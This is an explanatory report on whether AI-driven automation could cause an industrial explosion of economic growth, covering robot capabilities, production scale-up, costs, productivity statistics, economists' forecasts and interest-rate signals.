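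Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take five and a half years if output doubled every 20 months. Cheap production would also create demand for things that few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions. Consumer demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the early part of an industrial explosion, as long as the people who want the goods can pay for them. Demand is a weaker reason to expect growth to continue for ten or twenty doublings.

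### Slow adoption

Firms have usually taken decades to make full use of a major invention. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households. Steam engines added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and 0.38% a year for the next 20. According to Fortune (2026), investment in computers also produced little visible gain in efficiency between the 1970s and the 1990s, before the benefits arrived.

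Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption make little difference to the forecast. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

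The comparison with new workers is reasonable for a robot that could walk into an existing factory and do a job there, but most early robots will probably be less adaptable, and their owners will have to rearrange production around them. The rapid uptake of generative AI is weak evidence about how quickly factories would automate, because using a chatbot requires far less change than rebuilding a plant. A better reason to expect a short delay is that new companies could build automated factories, reinvest what they earn and outgrow established firms, even if those firms never changed. This would require only a small share of national investment at first, but it would also require land, power connections and permits.

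Jobs that combine many tasks may also change slowly. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones says this is because they do more than read scans. Automating three-quarters of a job can make the person who does the remaining quarter more valuable.

### Regulation and the votes against data centres

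Voters can also restrict the construction that fast growth requires. In November 2026, for instance, local votes in the United States went against data centres.

Binder's main argument about regulation is that companies can go around local bans, as when a town rejects a data centre and the company builds it elsewhere. An automated economy could operate almost anywhere, and the profits would be enormous, so if one US state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the profits instead. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would work only if it kept every other country from buying or developing the machines.

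Simple arithmetic supports Binder's view if the countries that allow full automation can supply themselves. If those countries had a quarter of the world's industry and doubled their output every year, they would match today's world output in two years. If they had a sixteenth, they would need four years. Widespread bans would then delay the explosion by only a few years.

But the argument holds only if the people who decide also gain. People who live near a data centre may have to put up with noise and higher electricity bills, while most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Companies could offer towns more money, and some towns would probably accept. Companies would have to keep finding willing towns, though, because each doubling of industry needs roughly as much new construction as everything built before it. Mines, power lines and factories can provoke the same opposition as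 data centres.

Competition also does not always overcome restraint. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China went on building them. Germany's decision did not stop nuclear power worldwide, which fits Binder's argument, but China's expansion did not lead Germany to reverse it. The pressure to compete would be much greater if a rival's whole economy were doubling every year, though it would be weaker in the early years, before anyone had seen such growth.

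Restrictions could be most effective where there are few suppliers. Towns can't easily coordinate restrictions, but only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and a few governments could limit sales of those chips. Governments can also restrict AI models quickly. Binder mentions that the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its release.

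Jones gives a reason why governments might want to restrict AI before its economic benefits arrive. Weak links delay the gains, because nearly all of them have to improve before output rises much, but damage to a single link can do great harm. Somebody could use an AI that is very good at programming to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before robots can build factories. Such a disaster could persuade many governments to restrict AI at the same time, which might leave the industry few permissive countries to move to.

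## How close are robots to doing the physical work?

The calculations in which output doubles every year assume that machines can do all the physical work, which they still cannot do at the end of 2026. Robots move goods around warehouses reliably and do a few other jobs in places arranged to suit them, but they cannot replace a typical builder, cleaner or assembly worker. Most still repeat narrow sequences of movements under a fixed program or remote control, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), an announcement from Google DeepMind. Robots are improving fast, though. The best scores on tests of robot control rose more between September and November 2026 than in the whole year before.

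### What a general-purpose robot needs

To take over varied manual work, a robot has to recognise and locate the objects in front of it. It has to plan a series of steps, carry them out with hands that adjust when something slips or bends, and detect when a step has failed. Its joints and fingers have to last for months of shifts, and its battery has to last for at least part of a shift.

Getting from place to place is the most advanced of these abilities. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), explains that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Mining companies already run thousands of driverless trucks.

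Hands are much less reliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's own success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, which it released in July 2026. A humanoid with multi-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It succeeded in 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and 32% of attempts at a dustpan task.

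Batteries limit how long robots can run without being plugged in. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours. Wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Some of the best evidence on endurance comes from a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed. Folding napkins is an easy test, though, and a hand with dozens of small motors has many more parts that can break.

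### How engineers train robots

Engineers usually teach a robot a task by having a person perform it hundreds of times with the robot by remote control. They then train a neural network to produce similar movements from the camera images. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he underestimated this method. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence turned a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though he had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch.

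Robot developers now usually train a large model on broad data first, often images and text as well as robot recordings, and then train it further on the particular task. Models that turn images and an instruction into movements are called vision-language-action models. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained for a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

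Robots can practice in simulation without wearing out parts or breaking objects. The chip company NVIDIA trained a humanoid controller called HOVER this way, and according to *Simulation and Human Mocap* it worked on a real robot without further training. Walking transfers from simulation to real robots better than handling objects does, because it's hard to simulate exactly how a finger presses on something soft or slippery.

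In a newer approach, a general language model processes camera images and writes code or commands that move the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made motions, its success rate was 25% on an easier test. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* identifies slowness as a weakness of such systems, because the model takes time to reason between commands.

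The main problem with all these methods is that skills may not carry over to new objects and places. A robot trained to turn one key, for example, may be useless with another. Rivière and Denain consider this the chief obstacle to wider use. Physical Intelligence's robots are a partial exception, having folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in an unfamiliar home.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released another model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model so far. The company also reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American firm Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. Another AI model tracked the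 whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the bins and the production line were real, but it covers only one job with one type of part. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or whether the robot kept up with the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. The number of attempts matters because with 24 successes in 25 tries, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, while with 2,400 in 2,500, it would almost certainly be within a percentage point of 96%.

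Most jobs consist of many steps, so a robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time can still often fail to finish the job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
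| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would finish a 50-step job about one time in eight. To finish the job 96% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.92% of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A robot may fail repeatedly on one awkward bracket and never on the others, in which case more of its runs would be error-free than the table suggests. Robots can also correct some mistakes. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's planning model ER 2 can find the last step a robot completed correctly and carry on from there. If a robot noticed nine in ten of its failures and retried each of those once, a 96% success rate per step would rise to 99.5%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps would rise from 13% to 76%. Noticing mistakes may therefore help more than making slightly fewer of them, at least where a failed attempt doesn't break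 anything.

### Language models at the controls

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

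The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal every time. On the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts.

None of the models could manage certain household chores. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and none ended a run with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine. A piano key stays in place, but cloth changes shape when a robot grips it, and a dish has to go into a narrow slot at the right angle.

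The test measured whether a model could learn a task from a little practice and repeat it in a new room. The robot was simulated, so the test did not measure how well a model handles worn gears, hot motors or a faulty camera. Simulated cloth and water also only approximate the real things.

In an October test, four slightly older language models all beat a purpose-trained robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at actions such as opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after being prompted to hold the handles.

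Results on real robots are poorer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests into a single ranking. In one test with real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

The same ranking shows that progress has sped up. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. If the pace since September continued for another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of those hardest tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them.

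The faster projection is based on very little data. Playground measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores an older one, and those odds rose about ninefold in three months. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days apart, account for a fivefold rise. Playground thinks AI companies have begun training their language models specifically for robots. If so, the jump could be a one-time gain from starting that training, or more jumps could follow.

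### Where robots work now, and what people still do there

Amazon has put more than a million robots into its warehouses, though most have little autonomy. One of the more capable is Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows items and picks them from storage at close to human speed, using different grips for books and bags of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

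People still do the parts of the job that vary. When Vulcan cannot handle an item, it calls for a worker. Stretch cannot start until an employee brings it to the right container. Cleaning robots from Loki Robotics have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for six months, but staff have had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations.

Factories are starting to use the new robots for assembly too. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs, and claims human speed and 99% reliability. The work is difficult because the cables bend and sag, but the robot always handles the same kind of pack. Construction sites, by contrast, change every day, and robots there mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or surveying. That is a problem for the growth calculations, in which construction is the largest industry of a fast-growing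 economy.

Factories that make robots still need people. Agility Robotics, an American company, plans a staff of 500 for a plant meant to build 10,000 humanoids a year, or 20 per employee. The 500 don't include the people who make the motors, gears and chips.

### How many robots there are, and what they cost

For the numbers, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated world production of each type in 2025.

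| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The slow growth in sales of robot arms is better evidence of demand from factories, which already buy arms for the repetitive jobs they do well.

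Chinese firms are strong in the newer types of robot. Unitree alone sells about 40% of the world's four-legged robots, and Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, selling basic models for about $1,600. Unitree's child-sized G1 humanoid costs $13,500. Full-size American humanoids range in price from $20,000 for 1X's Neo to about $130,000 for Figure's, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its Optimus.

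In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid now costs about $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. The cost would then reach $30,000, the figure in Binder's central case, after between five and six doublings. At that point the world would be making roughly 400,000 to 700,000 humanoids a year.

Makers' own targets are a poor guide to when that will happen. Agility's stated goal for its plant is 10,000 humanoids a year, but the plant currently makes between 150 and 500. Figure has delivered 350 of its latest humanoids, according to CNMRA, and says it has gone from building one a day to one an hour. At that rate, its expected weekly output of about 55 means the line runs for only a third of the week. AgentScout's *Humanoid Robots Hit Production Scale* (2026) reports that Tesla is converting a car factory in California to make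 up to a million Optimus robots a year. That would be about 60 times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025.

### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They assumed that money would be no obstacle and that ordinary human workers would build the factories.

The first delay is building the factories. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a Western car plant might take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would be needed to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which are small numbers for the world economy.

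Parts are the second constraint. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but there is a shortage of precision reducers, the compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including about six planetary gearboxes. The world makes only 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if no one else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Still, reducers are much easier to make than chips. They don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding production.

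If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Wartime production offers some support for growth this fast. American fighter plane output grew by 25% a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and then nearly tripled each year.

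Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of full automation, which is somewhat more optimistic than the Epoch AI estimate. Binder's figure includes robots of every shape, while Epoch AI's covers only humanoids and excludes robots that help to build more robots. Ten million humanoids a year would still be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

### When a robot would pay for itself

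Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, by doing 1,000 hours of work at $30 an hour. This assumes that the robot works nonstop, is as fast as a person and never needs help.

Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. The next table starts with a robot that works 20 hours a day, then adds costs one at a time. The amounts for supervision and repairs are illustrative.

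| Assumptions, added in turn | Saved per hour | Hours to repay $30,000 | Time at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as a person | $30 | 1,000 | 7 weeks |
| A third as fast | $10 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| One supervisor at $30 an hour for every ten robots | $7 | 4,300 | 7 months |
| Repairs at $1 an hour | $6 | 5,000 | 8 months |
| A fifth as fast instead | $2 | 15,000 | 2 years |
| A tenth as fast instead | −$1 | Never | Never |

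A robot that paid for itself in eight months would still be an excellent investment. At Figure's price of $130,000, the same robot would take three years to pay for itself, which many companies would accept if it lasted that long. Slowness is a bigger problem where the pace of work is fixed. On an assembly line, three slow robots would have to share one person's work, and there may not be room for them.

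The number of robots each person can supervise depends on how often the robots fail. A robot that handles 100 parts an hour with a 96% success rate makes four mistakes an hour. If a person needs two minutes to fix each one, that person can look after about seven robots. With a 99.9% success rate, the same person could look after 300. If robots work at a third of human speed, three of them do the work of one person, so having one supervisor for every three robots would save no labor.

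The table also leaves out the cost of computing. Playground's figures for the hardest real-robot tasks, $115 for 30 minutes, come to $230 an hour, far more than the worker earns. Failing less often would make each finished task cheaper, but not each hour of operation. Computing would have to become nearly 40 times cheaper before the robot that saves $6 an hour could earn anything. If the cost of a given amount of AI work kept falling by nearly nine-tenths a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, that would take less than two years. Smaller models built for robots could reach that cost sooner, because they don't need a large language model to process every movement.

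## Is faster growth visible yet, and what do forecasters expect?

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centres creates demand for labour and materials now, as any construction boom does. Using AI can also let the same workforce produce more, and only the second effect would be an early sign of deep automation.

US growth has risen but is still within its ordinary range. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1% (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Single quarters vary a lot. Growth was just 0.2% at the end of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), and over the four quarters from then through the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew by about 2.2%.

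### Productivity

Output per hour worked is a better guide to what AI use has achieved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these yearly growth rates.

| | Year to Q3 2026 | Since late 2019 | 2007 to 2019 | Long-term average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses outside farming | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% (since 1947) |
| Manufacturing | −0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.0% (since 1987) |

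Productivity growth has returned to its long-term average after a poor decade, but it has not recovered at all in manufacturing, the sector that would have to grow fastest in an industrial explosion.

In the third quarter alone, productivity outside farming grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises such figures. In early 2026 it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It now calls 4.9% the highest rate since 2020, so it must have lowered the 5.2% figure.

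Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker. Total factor productivity, which adjusts for this, has grown only modestly. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence yet of a lasting acceleration in either measure. They add that the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity growth surged.

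Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity. Suppose nine workers each produce $100 an hour and a tenth worker produces $40. If the tenth worker leaves, the average rises by about 6%, although nobody has become more productive. An Economist article from March 2026, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, argues that tighter immigration policy has had this effect by removing workers from farming and construction.

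Comparing industries is one way to look for AI's contribution. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries using more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that AI adoption explains little of the national improvement, most of which comes from a few industries. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) also finds higher growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but those industries were already growing faster before the current AI tools existed, and the gap has stayed about the same.

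Evidence from abroad does not suggest a general AI boom either. Quartz reports that US productivity has recently grown by about 2% a year, faster than in the advanced European economies. European firms can buy much the same AI models, so access to AI cannot explain the gap, though American firms may be using the models more.

### AI investment and GDP

GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If an American company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, US investment and US imports both rise by $1 million, so US GDP does not change and Taiwan's GDP rises. Estimates of how much the AI boom has added to American growth differ mainly because analysts treat these imports differently.

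The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information-processing equipment and software, Gizmodo reports. Goldman Sachs concluded that AI had added "basically zero" to growth that year. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts technology investment at 44 to 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The range depends on what counts as technology, and neither figure subtracts imports.

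Soto and colleagues, who do subtract imports, estimate that AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without subtracting net imports of computers and parts, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points. In the third quarter, AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), so they roughly cancelled out in accounting terms.

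Even the net contribution lasts only while spending keeps rising. If companies spend $500 billion on data centres this year and the same amount next year, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth.

The boom has also taken resources from other kinds of investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, while investment in computers rose at a rate of 37.4%. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, partly because builders are scarce. Computer prices, which usually fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. Binder expects an industrial explosion to begin with this kind of competition for equipment and builders, but any large investment boom also begins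 with it.

### From writing code to finished software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their work is the best available test of whether gains on individual tasks lead to more finished products.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review). By April 2026 active developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

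To estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and by nearly half as developers used the tools more. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when everyone's output rose at once. Better AI models may have caused that rise, but the researchers could not determine whether they did, so AI multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1 in total.

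The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer had twice as many to check, and people reviewed only 68% of them, down from 89%. AI systems reviewed most of the code instead. The gain was 44% in newer codebases but only 12% in older ones, too little to rule out chance.

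He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. The company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, and developers chose when to start using it and how much. The study also counts code changes but doesn't measure whether customers got a better product.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring that. For a sample of more than 100,000 developers, they combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows how output changed for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

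| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work still needed to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of newly launched apps did not.

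This supports the weak-link argument, with some reservations. A release with three times as many improvements still counts as one release. The study does not cover software firms write for their own use, and its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads. It also does not show that people will keep doing the steps they do now. At He and colleagues' company, AI took over much of the reviewing in less than a year.

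The study also helps explain why national statistics show so little. Software is such a small part of the US economy that a 30% rise in its real output would raise GDP by only about 0.6%, spread over several years. A change that small is easy to miss when a single revision can move quarterly growth estimates by 0.9 points.

### How forecasters reach their numbers

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known low forecast, and the Nobel laureate's estimate that Binder rejects. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work:

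- AI could help with about 20% of work, and using it would be profitable for 23% of that within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all work.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is about 57% of total cost, so the overall saving is 15.4%.
- 4.6% of 15.4% is 0.71%.

AI therefore raises total factor productivity by 0.71% over the whole decade, or 0.07% a year. Some extra investment brings the effect on GDP to about 1%. (A later version of the paper has 0.66% instead of 0.71%.)

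The inputs reflect AI from about 2023. The 27% comes from early experiments with writing and customer support, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. AI has become more capable since then. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the autocomplete tools of that period raised the number of code commits by 40%, while later agents brought the total gain to 180%.

The same multiplication would give 7.1% over a decade, ten times as much, if AI could help with half of all work, using it were profitable for half of that work, and the saving on labour were 50%. But no inputs could produce explosive growth. If AI did all work at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out both machines that build more machines and AI that speeds up research.

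Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reach higher figures in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They first assume that AI will raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. This would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth if AI matches the digital boom of the late 1990s, and 1.3 if it matches electricity in the 1920s. They also apply Acemoglu's formula using their own reading of the evidence, and get between 0.07 and 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68. Aghion also helped develop the theory of growth explosions, so a forecaster can accept that AI could cause one and still expect modest gains over the next decade.

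AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reviews forecasts that range from 0.1 to 30 points a year. BMO, a Canadian bank, lists several more, and the table combines both sets.

| Forecaster | Points added to annual growth | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI helps with few tasks and saves a little on each |
| Most private-sector economists | 0.1 to 0.3 | Various |
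| OECD | About 0.5 | Regulation and habit slow adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.8 to 1.3 | AI resembles electricity or computers |
| Anthropic | 1.0 to 1.2, cut from 1.8 | Time that its own AI saves on tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Firms invest wherever AI is profitable |
| Highest in AI Frontiers' review | 30 | AI automates most work, including research |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some are for productivity and others for GDP. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year. But Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, so the gap between the yearly rates is more than 200-fold.

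AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to three questions: whether AI will learn tasks with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough; whether institutions will let firms use it; and whether it can automate research. The answers affect the forecasts far more than the arithmetic does. Forecasters in the middle of the table all assume that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did. Those with the highest forecasts assume that it will replace labour in general, so their forecasts belong with the theoretical growth models. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, any growth explosion is decades away unless machines improve much faster than they have in most of the economy.

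AI's contribution to growth is also hard to measure. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and computers may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. If AI does the same, growth could be a full percentage point a year higher than it would have been without AI, but no higher than it was before.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for changes that should appear in economic data before growth explodes. In his model, computers and software gradually replace other inputs. As they do, productivity and wage growth should accelerate, a larger share of income should go to the owners of capital, and computing should make up a larger share of that capital. Most of his tests were negative. A few trends moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that any explosion would be about a century away.

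The latest data still shows little clear evidence of deep automation. Productivity growth is about average, and real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The share of business income going to information technology fell between the late 1990s and the early 2020s, though the current boom in data centres may be reversing that. The clearest sign of automation is the fall in workers' share of output to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. But that share can fall for many reasons, including stronger monopolies, so on its own it is weak evidence.

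Nordhaus's tests looked for gradual trends, so they would not have given advance warning of an acceleration started by a sudden improvement in AI, which could still happen.

### What interest rates imply

Investors look ahead, so interest rates might reveal an acceleration before output does. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if markets expected explosive growth soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people would see little point in saving.

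Binder's formula for saving, turned around, shows how large the effect could be:

r = ρ + θg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ and θ again measure impatience and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Suppose investors were sure that growth would be 2% for seven years and then 30% for three. With θ at 1.5, the ten-year real rate would be about 12.6 percentage points higher than if they expected 2% throughout.

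Nothing like that has happened. The rate on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year. Baker reports that most observers attribute the rise to AI spending, but suspects that it happened because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. Inflation had reached 3.8% by October, so part of the rise may not be in the real rate. Even if AI spending is responsible, rates could have risen because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, rather than because investors expect faster growth in the 2030s.

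Investors therefore don't seem to think explosive growth within ten years is likely, but they could still consider it a real possibility. If investors in the example above thought the boom had a 10% chance, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. The rise is small because they would still be saving mainly for the other 90% of cases, in which they stay poorer and need the money more.

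The formula also treats everyone as one typical consumer. If most of the gains went to a few owners, other people would have no reason to borrow against future income, and workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Investors could also be wrong, and their mistake could persist because anyone who bets that rates are far too low may have to wait years for the bet to pay off.

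### Telling slow growth from fast

The table lists some of the indicators proposed by Soto and colleagues and by AI Frontiers, along with signs that follow from the programmer studies and Binder's calculations.

| What to watch | If growth stays slow | If much faster growth is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in industries exposed to AI | Their lead over other industries stays the same | Their lead widens |
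| Software | Releases and use lag far behind the amount of code | Releases and use catch up |
| Pay | Falls in easily automated jobs, holds up in nursing and skilled trades | Gaps between occupations shrink as AI learns harder tasks |
| Research | Results depend on the number of researchers | Results rise with spending on computing |
| Machinery and metals | Output grows by a few per cent a year | Output grows by tens of per cent a year |

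Some of these signs would be clearer than others, and some would appear sooner. Pay gaps can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. Clinical trials take years no matter how quickly a drug is designed, but the software figures could change within months.

Settling the smaller disagreements between forecasters will take years of national productivity data. If chance typically puts annual growth about 1.5 percentage points above or below its average, it would take roughly nine years to be confident that growth had risen by one point. Forecasters who expect AI to add 0.1 points to annual growth and those who expect 1.5 could therefore both still seem reasonable in 2030. A five-point rise would stand out within a year.

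An industrial explosion should be visible even earlier in factory output, because machinery and metals grow first in Binder's investment plan. US manufacturing output has grown by 0.1% a year since late 2019, and at that rate it would take about 700 years to double.

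## Who would own the output, and what would happen to everyone else?

Most people now get their share of the economy's output by working. If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines. Everyone else would live on savings, wages from the few jobs that people still wanted humans to do, or payments from the government.

### What would stay scarce

Robots could build houses, cook, clean and drive, in addition to making more robots, so most goods and many services could become cheap. It would still take years to reach the tenfold output that Binder thinks everyone would need to live like a wealthy American. An economy that reinvested half of its output, instead of about a fifth as today, would need to produce about 16 times as much to leave the same amount for consumption, which takes four doublings. If the first doubling took four years, the second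 two years and the last two 20 months each, as Binder's calculations suggest, this would take a little over nine years.

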